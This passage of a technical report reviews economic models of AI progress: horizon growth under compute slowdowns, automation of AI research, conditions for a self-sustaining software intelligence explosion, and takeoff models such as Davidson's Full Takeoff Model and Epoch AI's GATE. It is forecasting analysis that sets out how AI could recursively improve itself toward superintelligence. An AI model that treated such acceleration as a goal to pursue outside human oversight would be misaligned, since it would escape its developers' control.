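If the laboratory divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and K both grow at the rate of the total, g. Substituting gives:

growth of H = ε × (1 + r) × g

A slowdown in compute therefore acts through both terms in the brackets.

Proportionality also requires ε to stay constant. Between 2019 and 2025, H and total compute both grew at roughly steady rates, and r is constant by assumption, so ε must have been constant too. F is therefore a power law, with H proportional to E^ε. If the power law continues, halving g halves the growth rate of H, so a horizon that doubled every 7 months would double every 14 months.

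To use the result, a forecaster doesn't need to know ε or r:

future growth of H = future growth of compute × (past growth of H ÷ past growth of compute)

At OpenAI, the two past rates were almost equal, so the ratio is about 1. The formula predicts a similar ratio, 0.89, from independent estimates, with ε at 0.454 and r at 0.95, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI.

The formula assumes that the division of compute between training and experiments stays fixed. Whitfill and colleagues point out that changes in the division wouldn't matter if the share for experiments equalled r times the share for training. With r near 1, that would require an even split, but final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so changes in the division do matter. The error is still modest for plausible changes. If training compute grew 4x a year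 and experiment compute 3x, the formula would understate horizon growth by about 10%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the power law holds, ln H plotted against ln C should form a straight line within a model family, because its models share the same software, and the slope should be the same across families. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from its scores on other benchmarks.

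They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906).

The points may have levelled off at the top because Meta trained the Llama models on the same amount of text whatever their size, so the largest model used its compute less efficiently. The researchers used the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's actual compute with the minimum that would have achieved the same loss, and R² rose to 0.949.

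The fit covers about four orders of magnitude in compute, but only two families, and some levelling off remained after the adjustment. The test also examines only the link from effective compute to the horizon. It provides no evidence that experiment compute drives software progress, the more disputed half of the model, and any other theory with a constant ε would pass equally well.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore tried a version in which ε falls as compute grows. It fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and made the forecast much more sensitive to a slowdown. The delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. If returns to compute diminish in this way, the delays in their main forecast are too short.

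### The forecast under OpenAI's projected compute

Applying the proportionality rule to OpenAI's spending projections moves the forecast date for AI completing one-month tasks at 50% reliability back four years, from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The size of each delay depends on how much progress remains when the slowdown begins:

delay = doublings remaining × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

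If compute grows 1.4x a year after 2028, as in the earlier reconstruction of OpenAI's projections, the horizon doubles every 25 months instead of every 7. Each doubling still needed at the start of 2028 then delays the forecast date by about 18 months, so a four-year delay corresponds to 2.7 remaining doublings.

The 80% horizon is about five times shorter, so it needs another 2.3 doublings. These add 3.4 years, which accounts for the difference between the four-year and seven-year delays. Longer tasks also need more doublings, so they take longer to reach. This arithmetic is only approximate. It gives a one-year delay for one-week tasks, but Whitfill and colleagues find a two-year delay.

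Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays, while the gradual adjustment of software progress could cut the four-year figure by more than a third. The forecast also starts from a horizon that doubles every seven months, but growth has been faster since 2024. AI could therefore pass the one-month milestone before the slowdown begins, in which case there would be no delay. The calculation is most useful for milestones that AI won't reach before compute growth slows.

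### When labour also drives research

Whitfill and colleagues relax the compute-only assumption in an appendix by adding human labour, L, through a Cobb-Douglas function. If α is labour's weight, horizon growth becomes:

growth of H = ε × [(1 + r(1 − α)) × g + rα × growth of L]

If a compute slowdown comes with an equal slowdown in hiring, the original result still holds. An equal slowdown is plausible because the same investors pay for both. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6x a year, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

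They set labour's weight at 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill, who gave that weight to compute. The mix-up makes little difference because human labour grows too slowly to make up for missing chips in either case. With compute growing 3.7x a year before the slowdown, the reduction is about 42% if labour's weight is 0.67 and 47% if it is 0.33.

AI labour behaves differently because it grows with the software. Suppose AI does all the research work, so that L is proportional to S times inference compute, and inference compute also grows at rate g. The growth of S then appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives:

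growth of S = r × g ÷ (1 − rα)

With r at 0.96 and α at 0.33, S grows 1.4 times as fast as compute, compared with 0.96 times when labour and compute grow at the same rate. Halving compute growth still halves the growth of S in the long run. But the ratio from 2019–2025 no longer gives the right forecast, because AI did little of the research in those years. If rα reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and software progress can accelerate without any growth in compute.

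Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI labour already matters to AI research. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. That would be a bad trade if experiment compute were the only input to research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

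The finding has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The scores come from an index of many benchmarks and don't measure time horizons. Even if training compute didn't cause the speedup, experiment compute may have contributed to it. Still, a rate that nearly doubles without faster growth in training compute is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio between the two.

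If the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth doubled permanently, the slow phase of the forecast would have a doubling time of about 12 months instead of 25, and each remaining doubling would add 5 months instead of 18. If the ratio kept rising, the forecast date would be much earlier still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One measured speedup at one company isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration will compound, because that depends on how quickly better AI produces further improvements and how quickly those improvements get harder to find.

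## How automated research feeds back, and when progress accelerates

AI can speed up research without making progress accelerate. Suppose a new AI system doubles the pace of research at a laboratory. Software efficiency (S) grows twice as fast for a while, then its growth slows as improvements get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain in S adds enough research effort to outweigh the rising difficulty.

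### The automation curve

METR calculates the automated share of research tasks, f, from effective compute, E:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (E ÷ E_half)^v

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v describes how quickly further gains in E automate the rest. f follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve when plotted against the logarithm of E. Thomas Kwa chose this curve partly because it is the simplest that stays between 0 and 1. He also expects that once AI does more than half of the work, each step in capability will automate a constant fraction of what remains.

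METR puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which means E must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise f from 50% to 73%.

The model assumes that AI does its share f of the tasks fast enough that they never delay the research. People then move to the remaining share, 1 − f, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Kwa estimates that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which would mean that AI was multiplying research labour by 1.33 to 2.

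Total research effort rises by less, because it also depends on compute. The table uses values from the middle of METR's ranges, 0.21 for the labour exponent and 2.85 for 1/v.

| Automated share, f | Speed-up of labour, 1/(1 − f) | Research effort with the same compute | Effective compute, relative to f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.2x | 1x |
| 0.9 | 10x | 1.6x | 520x |
| 0.99 | 100x | 2.6x | 490,000x |

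Kwa made the rule deliberately conservative by not letting extra work on automated tasks make up for too little work on the tasks humans still do. The AI Futures Project allows a little substitution between coding tasks, so with unlimited AI labour its speed-up is 1/(1 − f)^1.5, which is 32x at f = 0.9 and 1,000x at f = 0.99. Its coding automation curve also levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI eventually does all the coding.

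METR's assumptions are cautious enough to rule out an acceleration driven by software alone. When f is close to 1, the speed-up is roughly proportional to E^v, so a 1% rise in S raises labour by v% and research effort by v% times the labour exponent. The difficulty exponent, β, pulls the other way. With staff and compute fixed, growth in S accelerates only if:

labour exponent × v > β

The left side is at most 0.35 × 0.67, or about 0.23, while β is at least 0.3, so no simulation can meet the condition. Automation makes S grow faster, but continued rapid growth requires more chips or more people.

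### Research taste

Faster coding helps less once a laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* therefore tracks a second skill, research taste, which covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so the model multiplies experiment throughput by taste.

The model first simulates the automation of coding. AI's research taste then improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, at which point AI can do all the research. From there, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or progress stalls for lack of compute.

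In most of the fastest simulations, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last because of better taste alone. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. If compute and experiment throughput stay fixed, the Jones law gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

Growth accelerates if m is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

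This condition is demanding. If β is 0.5, taste must rise 3.2-fold for each tenfold gain in S. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, so a tenfold gain would have to take an AI from median taste almost to the 99.9th percentile. A second tenfold gain would have to multiply its taste by 3.2 again, taking it well beyond any researcher the forecasters could use for comparison. With Eli Lifland's parameter values, a taste-only singularity happens in 38% of simulations.

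Direct evidence about AI's taste is only starting to appear. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that AI's taste is improving, but m depends on how much more research the better decisions produce, which a win rate doesn't measure.

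METR's model has no separate variable for research taste. Kwa sees early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already requires, and he leaves out superhuman taste. If taste multiplies research effort, progress could accelerate in ways his model excludes.

### The test at fixed compute

The basic test for acceleration assumes that AI does all the research and that the supply of compute stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the amount of AI labour is proportional to S. If labour is the only input to research, R is proportional to S as well. The Jones law then becomes:

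growth rate of S = δR^λ ÷ S^β ∝ S^(λ − β)

As S rises, its growth rate increases if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and decreases if r is less than 1.

Equivalently, each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses a λ of 0.6 and an assumed three months for the first doubling.

| r | β | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer than the last | 50 months |
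| 1.0 | 0.6 | Constant | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7% shorter than the last | 22 months |

When r is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds 45 months, so the equation makes S infinite within four years. S can't become infinite in reality, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

Davidson and Houlden add a fixed supply of experiment compute as a second input in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their median r, which already describes returns to labour alone, is 1.2. But they give labour only half the weight in research, which also means that extra labour speeds up progress less. Each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, so the acceleration would be hard to notice at first.

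Most of the acceleration in Davidson and Houlden's forecast comes from the jump in the speed of software progress when full automation arrives. They define full automation as the point when a company can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Surveys of researchers and a simple production function suggest that this would speed up software progress by a factor of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then.

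At the median, a doubling that used to take three months takes 11 days. Even if r were only 0.8, so that progress slowed throughout the first year, S would double about 19 times in that year, compared with four times at the old pace. Whether r exceeds 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after the initial jump, but a forecaster also needs to know the size of that jump.

### A test for partly automated research

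People still do much of the work in AI research, so a test that assumes full automation can't show what is happening now. Cunningham and colleagues derive a test that works at any level of automation. They define an acceleration as self-sustaining if progress speeds up while staff, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This requires a 1% rise in S to increase dS/dt, the speed at which S improves, by more than 1%.

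In the Jones law, a 1% rise in S changes dS/dt by (1 − β)% directly. It also has an effect through AI research. Better software makes AI b% more capable, each 1% of extra capability raises research effort by a%, and each 1% of extra research effort raises dS/dt by λ%. Adding the two effects gives the condition:

(1 − β) + λ × a × b > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives:

r × a × b > 1

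The left side is the gain of the feedback loop. When AI does all the research and R is proportional to S, then a × b equals 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

To estimate the gain, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They use their estimate of 1 for r. In Epoch AI's data, a model's score rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. If better software has the same effect as more compute, b is 6.5, and the condition becomes:

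a > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

One more point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

The observed gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any more productive. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is:

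ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087

This is about 9% a point, and it gives the loop a gain of 0.56.

A gain of 0.56 is too low to sustain acceleration, but it still speeds up progress while other inputs are growing. Each improvement in software leads to a further improvement 56% as large, which leads to another 56% as large as that, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original improvement. A laboratory's progress could therefore roughly double in speed, as METR found at Anthropic in October 2026, and the laboratory would still need more chips and staff to keep up the new pace.

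### How easily the verdict flips

The 15% threshold depends on the assumption that S triples every year. If algorithmic progress is faster and research effort grows at the same rate, r is higher and the threshold is lower. The table shows the threshold for other growth rates of S, using both the reported fourfold productivity gain and a twofold gain.

| Growth in S per year | r | Gain in research needed per index point | Loop gain if AI raised productivity 4x | Loop gain if AI raised productivity 2x |
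|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 | 15.4% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9.4% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7.3% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With the fourfold gain, S would have to grow about 7x a year to reverse the conclusion. That threshold is above the 6x estimated from combined benchmarks and below Epoch AI's best guess of 10x. With a twofold gain, S would have to grow about 50x a year.

Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold again. If research effort had grown 5x a year instead of 3x, one index point would need to add 10.8% to research productivity even with S growing 10x. The 3x figure may be too low to pair with the 10x rate, because it leaves out spending on data, while the 10x rate includes gains from better data.

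The fourfold figure is also weak evidence. It comes from staff estimates of their own gains in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on the model. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. The calculation also combines gains reported for Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

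Even an accurate figure would probably overstate a. The survey concerns the work people do, and labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third, quadrupling its productivity raises research output 1.6-fold, or about 3% per index point. People have also started using AI much more, so part of the reported gain came from running more models, while a should include only the effect of more capable ones.

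On the other hand, averaging over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be about 9% a point, but the figure for the last four would be 17% a point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

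Spending offers another way to estimate a. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, a equals the share of its research budget that goes to AI inference, multiplied by the percentage increase in inference compute that one index point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates which imply that this increase is about 15% to 30%. For a to reach the 15.4% threshold, inference would have to take up at least 51% of research spending. If S grows 10x a year, 24% could be enough, but laboratories haven't published the share.

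### Capability and efficiency

AI can add to research by doing more kinds of tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, or by doing more work per unit of compute, which he calls efficiency. He shows that acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough.

Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, measured in researchers. If research tasks are complements, research effort can't exceed either of these limits:

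R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L ÷ (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The limit L + X is the total supply of labour. A laboratory with 1,000 people and AI labour worth 3,000 researchers can't have effective labour worth more than 4,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do. Once f reaches 0.75, automating more tasks doesn't increase effective labour, because the laboratory has no spare AI labour to assign to them. Only more efficient AI can raise this limit when compute is fixed.

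The other limit comes from the tasks that only people can do, and it applies even if AI labour is unlimited. If σ is 0, the limit is METR's speed-up of 1/(1 − f). If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's value, the limit is about 370x at f = 0.9. More efficient AI can't raise this limit, so if f rises too slowly, the tasks left to people eventually slow the whole process.

Tadepalli turns the two requirements into returns that he can estimate from growth rates:

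efficiency returns = growth of AI efficiency ÷ growth of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

Progress accelerates only if both exceed 1. Tadepalli measures growth in research labour by staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have grown 2.4x a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.86. He estimates that AI efficiency has grown 2.5x a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.92, which gives efficiency returns of 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

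No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates the human-only share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He finds that, among long tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^−1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining work.

Since 2023, horizons have doubled every 131 days, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes about 46% of that growth to software. The calculation uses only this share because compute can't contribute when it is fixed. The human-only share therefore shrinks at 1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16 a year. Dividing this rate by 0.39 × 0.86 gives capability returns of about 3.45.

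He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that meet both conditions, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

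The main estimate of efficiency returns is so close to 1 that reasonable choices can move it to either side. Half of its weight is on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The rest is split equally between three estimates of training efficiency, one of which is only 1.09x a year because it leaves out improvements that depend on scale. Giving that estimate's weight to the other two training estimates raises efficiency returns to 1.24. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do, makes research effort grow faster and lowers the returns to 0.80. Tadepalli includes that faster growth only as the top of his range.

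Capability returns seem more likely to meet the condition, but the estimate relies on little data about long tasks. The exponent of 1.31 comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52 and capability returns to 1.37. Setting σ to 0 while keeping the original exponent gives capability returns of 1.35. If both changes are right, capability returns are 0.53 and the condition is not met.

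This also explains much of the difference from METR's model. Tadepalli's figures imply a v of about 0.9, while METR's range is 0.24 to 0.67. He therefore expects the same gain in effective compute to automate much more of the remaining work. He also assumes that AI's extra output on automated tasks can partly make up for slow progress on human ones. These assumptions are the main reason the two models differ on whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration, and no one has tested them on real research at a laboratory.

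### Experiments and exhausted ideas

The most serious objection to these positive results is that research may run short of experiments. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, and Cunningham and colleagues use a value of *r* for years when staff and experiment compute grew together. If the supply of chips were fixed, *a* would fall as AI labour grew, so a loop that passes their test today could fail it after another round of automation.

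Adding more AI labour may also stop helping once the AI runs out of good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which an AI agent tried to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest. The agent found some improvements cheaply, but its results levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. People could still find improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. Experiments in this contest are small and cheap, so a lack of ideas probably explains the plateau better than a lack of compute. The agent's results come from a single run, and a newer model might get further. But the study shows that, at least on this task, paying for more AI labour is a poor substitute for better AI.

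Uneven progress could also make an acceleration temporary. Suppose a training run spends equal amounts of compute on two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total compute by slightly less than half. Progress looks fast at first, then almost stops, because the process that AI can't improve now uses nearly all the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of models.

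### How far software can improve

Some improvements have an obvious limit. If a program uses half of a chip's potential speed, better code can at most double its efficiency. The limit for AI software as a whole is much harder to estimate.

Davidson and Houlden assume that training an AI that can do all AI research would take about 10^28 FLOP, and that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning. Training efficiency would therefore have to improve by four orders of magnitude for AI to learn as efficiently as a person, or by two to six after allowing for uncertainty.

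Human learning is probably far from optimal too. People see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and can't copy what they know directly to one another. Davidson and Houlden estimate that fixing such problems would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 6 to 16, though they acknowledge that much of this is guesswork.

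In their model, r falls to zero on the way to the limit, so the distance to the limit affects how long an acceleration lasts. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the distance, which is a little under two orders of magnitude if the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. Progress then starts to slow, though it could remain much faster than today for some time. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for more than two-thirds of the distance.

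There is little historical evidence for such large gains. Davidson and Houlden found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, but found no examples of much larger gains over any period. They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-driven acceleration would last more than one order of magnitude. With that limit, full automation could still cause a short burst of progress, but S would rise only about tenfold unless compute also grew.

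### Narrow gains

Software efficiency could also accelerate without a similar acceleration in what AI can do for the rest of the economy, because the feedback loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call skill at AI research a narrow capability and distinguish it from broad capabilities, which determine AI's effect on economic output. They think narrow capabilities are likely to accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, while many other jobs have no such test.

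Their condition for broad capabilities has an extra term for how the effect of software on those capabilities changes as software improves. Suppose a 1% rise in S raises dS/dt by 1.1%, so S is accelerating. If the same 1% rise weakens the effect of software on broad capabilities by 0.2%, the total is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Growth in broad capabilities then keeps slowing while software progress speeds up.

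A shortage of data could have this effect. AI systems can generate endless practice problems in coding and mathematics, but they can't learn how a particular company or hospital works without information from the people who work there.

The separation between narrow and broad capabilities might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that keeps learning after release. Either discovery would help AI with tasks where data are scarce, so a narrow acceleration could quickly become broad.

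## Compute growth as a result of investment and chip research

A software-driven acceleration can stall when laboratories run short of chips for experiments, so it matters how quickly chip supply could respond. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE calculate compute growth from investment and chip research instead of taking it from a projection.

### One time step of the Full Takeoff Model

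The model repeats one calculation for each period. It starts with the effective compute in the largest training run:

E = S × P × D

S is software efficiency, P is the computation a dollar buys, and D is the money spent on the run, so P × D is physical compute. E determines how many tasks AI can do. Since Davidson assumes AI research is easier to automate than other work, AI might do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

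Three production functions then calculate the period's output of goods and services, hardware research and software research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* defines each as a CES function that combines capital, human labour and effective compute, given the level of automation. In software research, physical compute for experiments replaces capital.

The next period starts from these outputs. Hardware research raises P, software research raises S, and a larger GDP pays for more machines and chips. E then rises, so AI can do more tasks.

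Automating a share f of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − f), the same factor by which it multiplies research labour in METR's model. Extra AI labour on the automated tasks can raise this factor to as much as 1/(1 − f)^3, using Davidson's best guess for how well tasks substitute for each other. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

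The supply of machines and equipment is another limit, because some tasks require them whether people or AI do the work. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGI with no additional machines would raise GDP about sixfold and hardware research about 100-fold.

### Investment after "wake-up"

Nobody in the Full Takeoff Model decides how much to invest, so Davidson sets the pace with a rule. Investment grows slowly until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Companies and governments then "wake up" to AI's potential, and investment speeds up. His report for Open Philanthropy gives these growth rates for the period after wake-up, before any help from AI:

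| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| World spending on AI compute | Doubles every 3 years |
| Share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run | 2x to 3x a year, up to a limit |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster |
| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years |

The range for the share of chips arises because Davidson gives two inconsistent growth rates for it, 3x a year and 72% a year in logarithmic terms, which is only 2.1x. His totals fit the lower figure, because effective compute grows about 5x a year while the share is rising and 2.5x a year afterwards.

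The share of chips used for the largest training run can rise quickly because it starts low. Grok 4's training run used 0.10% to 0.14% of the computation that the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could perform in a year at peak speed. Davidson expects the share to reach about 10% a few years after wake-up, which would make the largest run 70 to 100 times bigger without any new chips.

Progress in chips responds more slowly. Davidson estimates that each doubling of accumulated spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. He assumes that yearly spending grows about 5% a year before wake-up and 17% afterwards, but the accumulated total takes a long time to catch up:

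| Years after wake-up | Growth of accumulated research | Growth of computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 38% |
| 8 | 10.5% | 53% |
| Long run | 17% | 85% |

Davidson thinks this may be too slow, because hardware research budgets could quickly double before settling into steady growth. However, he isn't sure the industry could use so much extra money productively.

The loop through GDP is weaker at first. If AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. Effective compute is already growing at a logarithmic rate of at least 90% a year by then, so four more points make little difference. This loop becomes important only if the economy starts growing much faster than it ever has.

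### A takeoff of about three years

Davidson calls the time from 20% to 100% automation "takeoff". His forecast of its length depends heavily on his estimate that 100% automation requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20%.

That figure is a compromise between loose comparisons. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap of two orders of magnitude. In people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, which extrapolates to 120 points for a brain ten times as large, and a model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute.

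He first estimates the length of takeoff with a simple calculation that leaves out automation. A rising share of the world's chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three take about 7.5 years at growth of 2.5x a year, which he rounds to 8.

The full model includes more bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to 12 years, but AI's own contribution shortens it to 5. When Davidson draws many sets of parameters at random, the median gap is smaller and the median takeoff is about 4 years. The median takeoff falls to about 3 years when he allows for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work.

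| Percentile | Takeoff in the wider economy | Takeoff in AI software and chip research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 14.6 years |

Takeoffs of less than a year happen mostly when AGI needs relatively little compute. In those cases the gap is small, and the largest training run still uses such a small share of the world's chips that developers can cross most of the gap by increasing that share.

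Davidson's personal median for the wider economy is also 3 years, but he widened the range to 0.3 years at the 10th percentile and 20 years at the 90th because the model leaves out sudden breakthroughs and several kinds of delay. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years and puts AGI in 2045, two years later than his report does.

Help from AI systems that fall short of AGI moves the date about six years earlier than in Cotra's forecast, and faster growth in training budgets moves it about two years earlier. The default growth in software efficiency is only 1.4x a year, which is less than half the usual historical estimate on a logarithmic scale. The three-year figure is therefore more useful for showing how much the loops shorten takeoff than for forecasting how long takeoff will last.

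### How GATE decides what to invest

*GATE* uses a planner rather than a wake-up rule. The planner runs the whole economy and, in the basic version, knows how AI will develop. It tries to give a typical household as much consumption as possible over time, with future consumption counting for less. Each year, it divides output among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and other capital such as factories. It also divides the world's compute between training AI and running it.

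Buying more chips is worthwhile if households value the output the chips eventually produce more than the consumption they give up now. A planner who expects AI to automate most work therefore invests heavily before AI has automated much.

Chips wear out or become obsolete at a rate of about 30% a year, so the world's stock, C, changes as follows:

change in C = (I × P) − 0.3 × C

I is the value of new chips at ordinary prices, and P is again the computation a dollar buys. Since E = C × S:

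growth rate of E = growth rate of S + (I × P ÷ C) − 0.3

Software improvements apply to chips already in use, but hardware improvements take effect only as new chips are bought. If S doubled overnight, E would double immediately. If P doubled and spending stayed flat, C would take 2.3 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.3) to get halfway to its new level. A stock growing 2.6x a year would get halfway in about seven months, because most of its chips would be recent.

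GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive. Let x be the amount of new compute bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The price of each dollar's worth of chips is:

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

The parameter a sets the size of the extra cost, and χ sets how steeply it rises. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, the results are:

| New compute in a year, relative to the existing stock | Price per dollar's worth of chips |
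|---|---|
| 0.3x, enough to replace old chips | $1.33 |
| 1x | $2.33 |
| 3x | $7.00 |

Buying three times as much compute at once costs nine times as much, so even a planner who foresees full automation spreads purchases over several years.

GATE also slows research progress. As S and P approach their physical limits, their growth rates fall in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude remaining. Heat from computing eventually limits the stock of chips too, but that limit is hundreds of millions of times the capacity running at the end of 2025.

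### From automation to output in GATE

As in Davidson's model, the automated share of tasks rises with effective compute. The share stays at its present level until effective compute reaches a threshold, after which each tenfold increase automates the same number of additional tasks until none are left. If full automation requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than the threshold, and almost no tasks are automated at the start, each tenfold increase adds about 25 percentage points to the share.

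The planner can also let a model run for longer to do tasks that its training alone doesn't cover. In Epoch AI's example, 100 times as much inference compute can replace a training run ten times as large. This substitution has limits, so very hard tasks still require more training.

For each automated task, GATE converts the available compute into "digital workers", the number of people who could do the same amount of work. It adds them to the human workers and calculates:

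output = productivity × labour^(1 − α − μ) × capital^α × land^μ

In GATE, labour combines all tasks as complements, and land represents anything that investment can't increase. Productivity stays constant because the model leaves out technological progress outside AI.

Depending on the model's setting, people who lose their tasks to AI either move freely to other tasks or don't move at all. If AI has automated half of all tasks and digital workers are unlimited, total labour with Davidson's substitution parameter rises 8-fold when people move and 4-fold when they don't. With a weight of 0.6 on labour, output rises 3.5-fold in the first case and 2.3-fold in the second.

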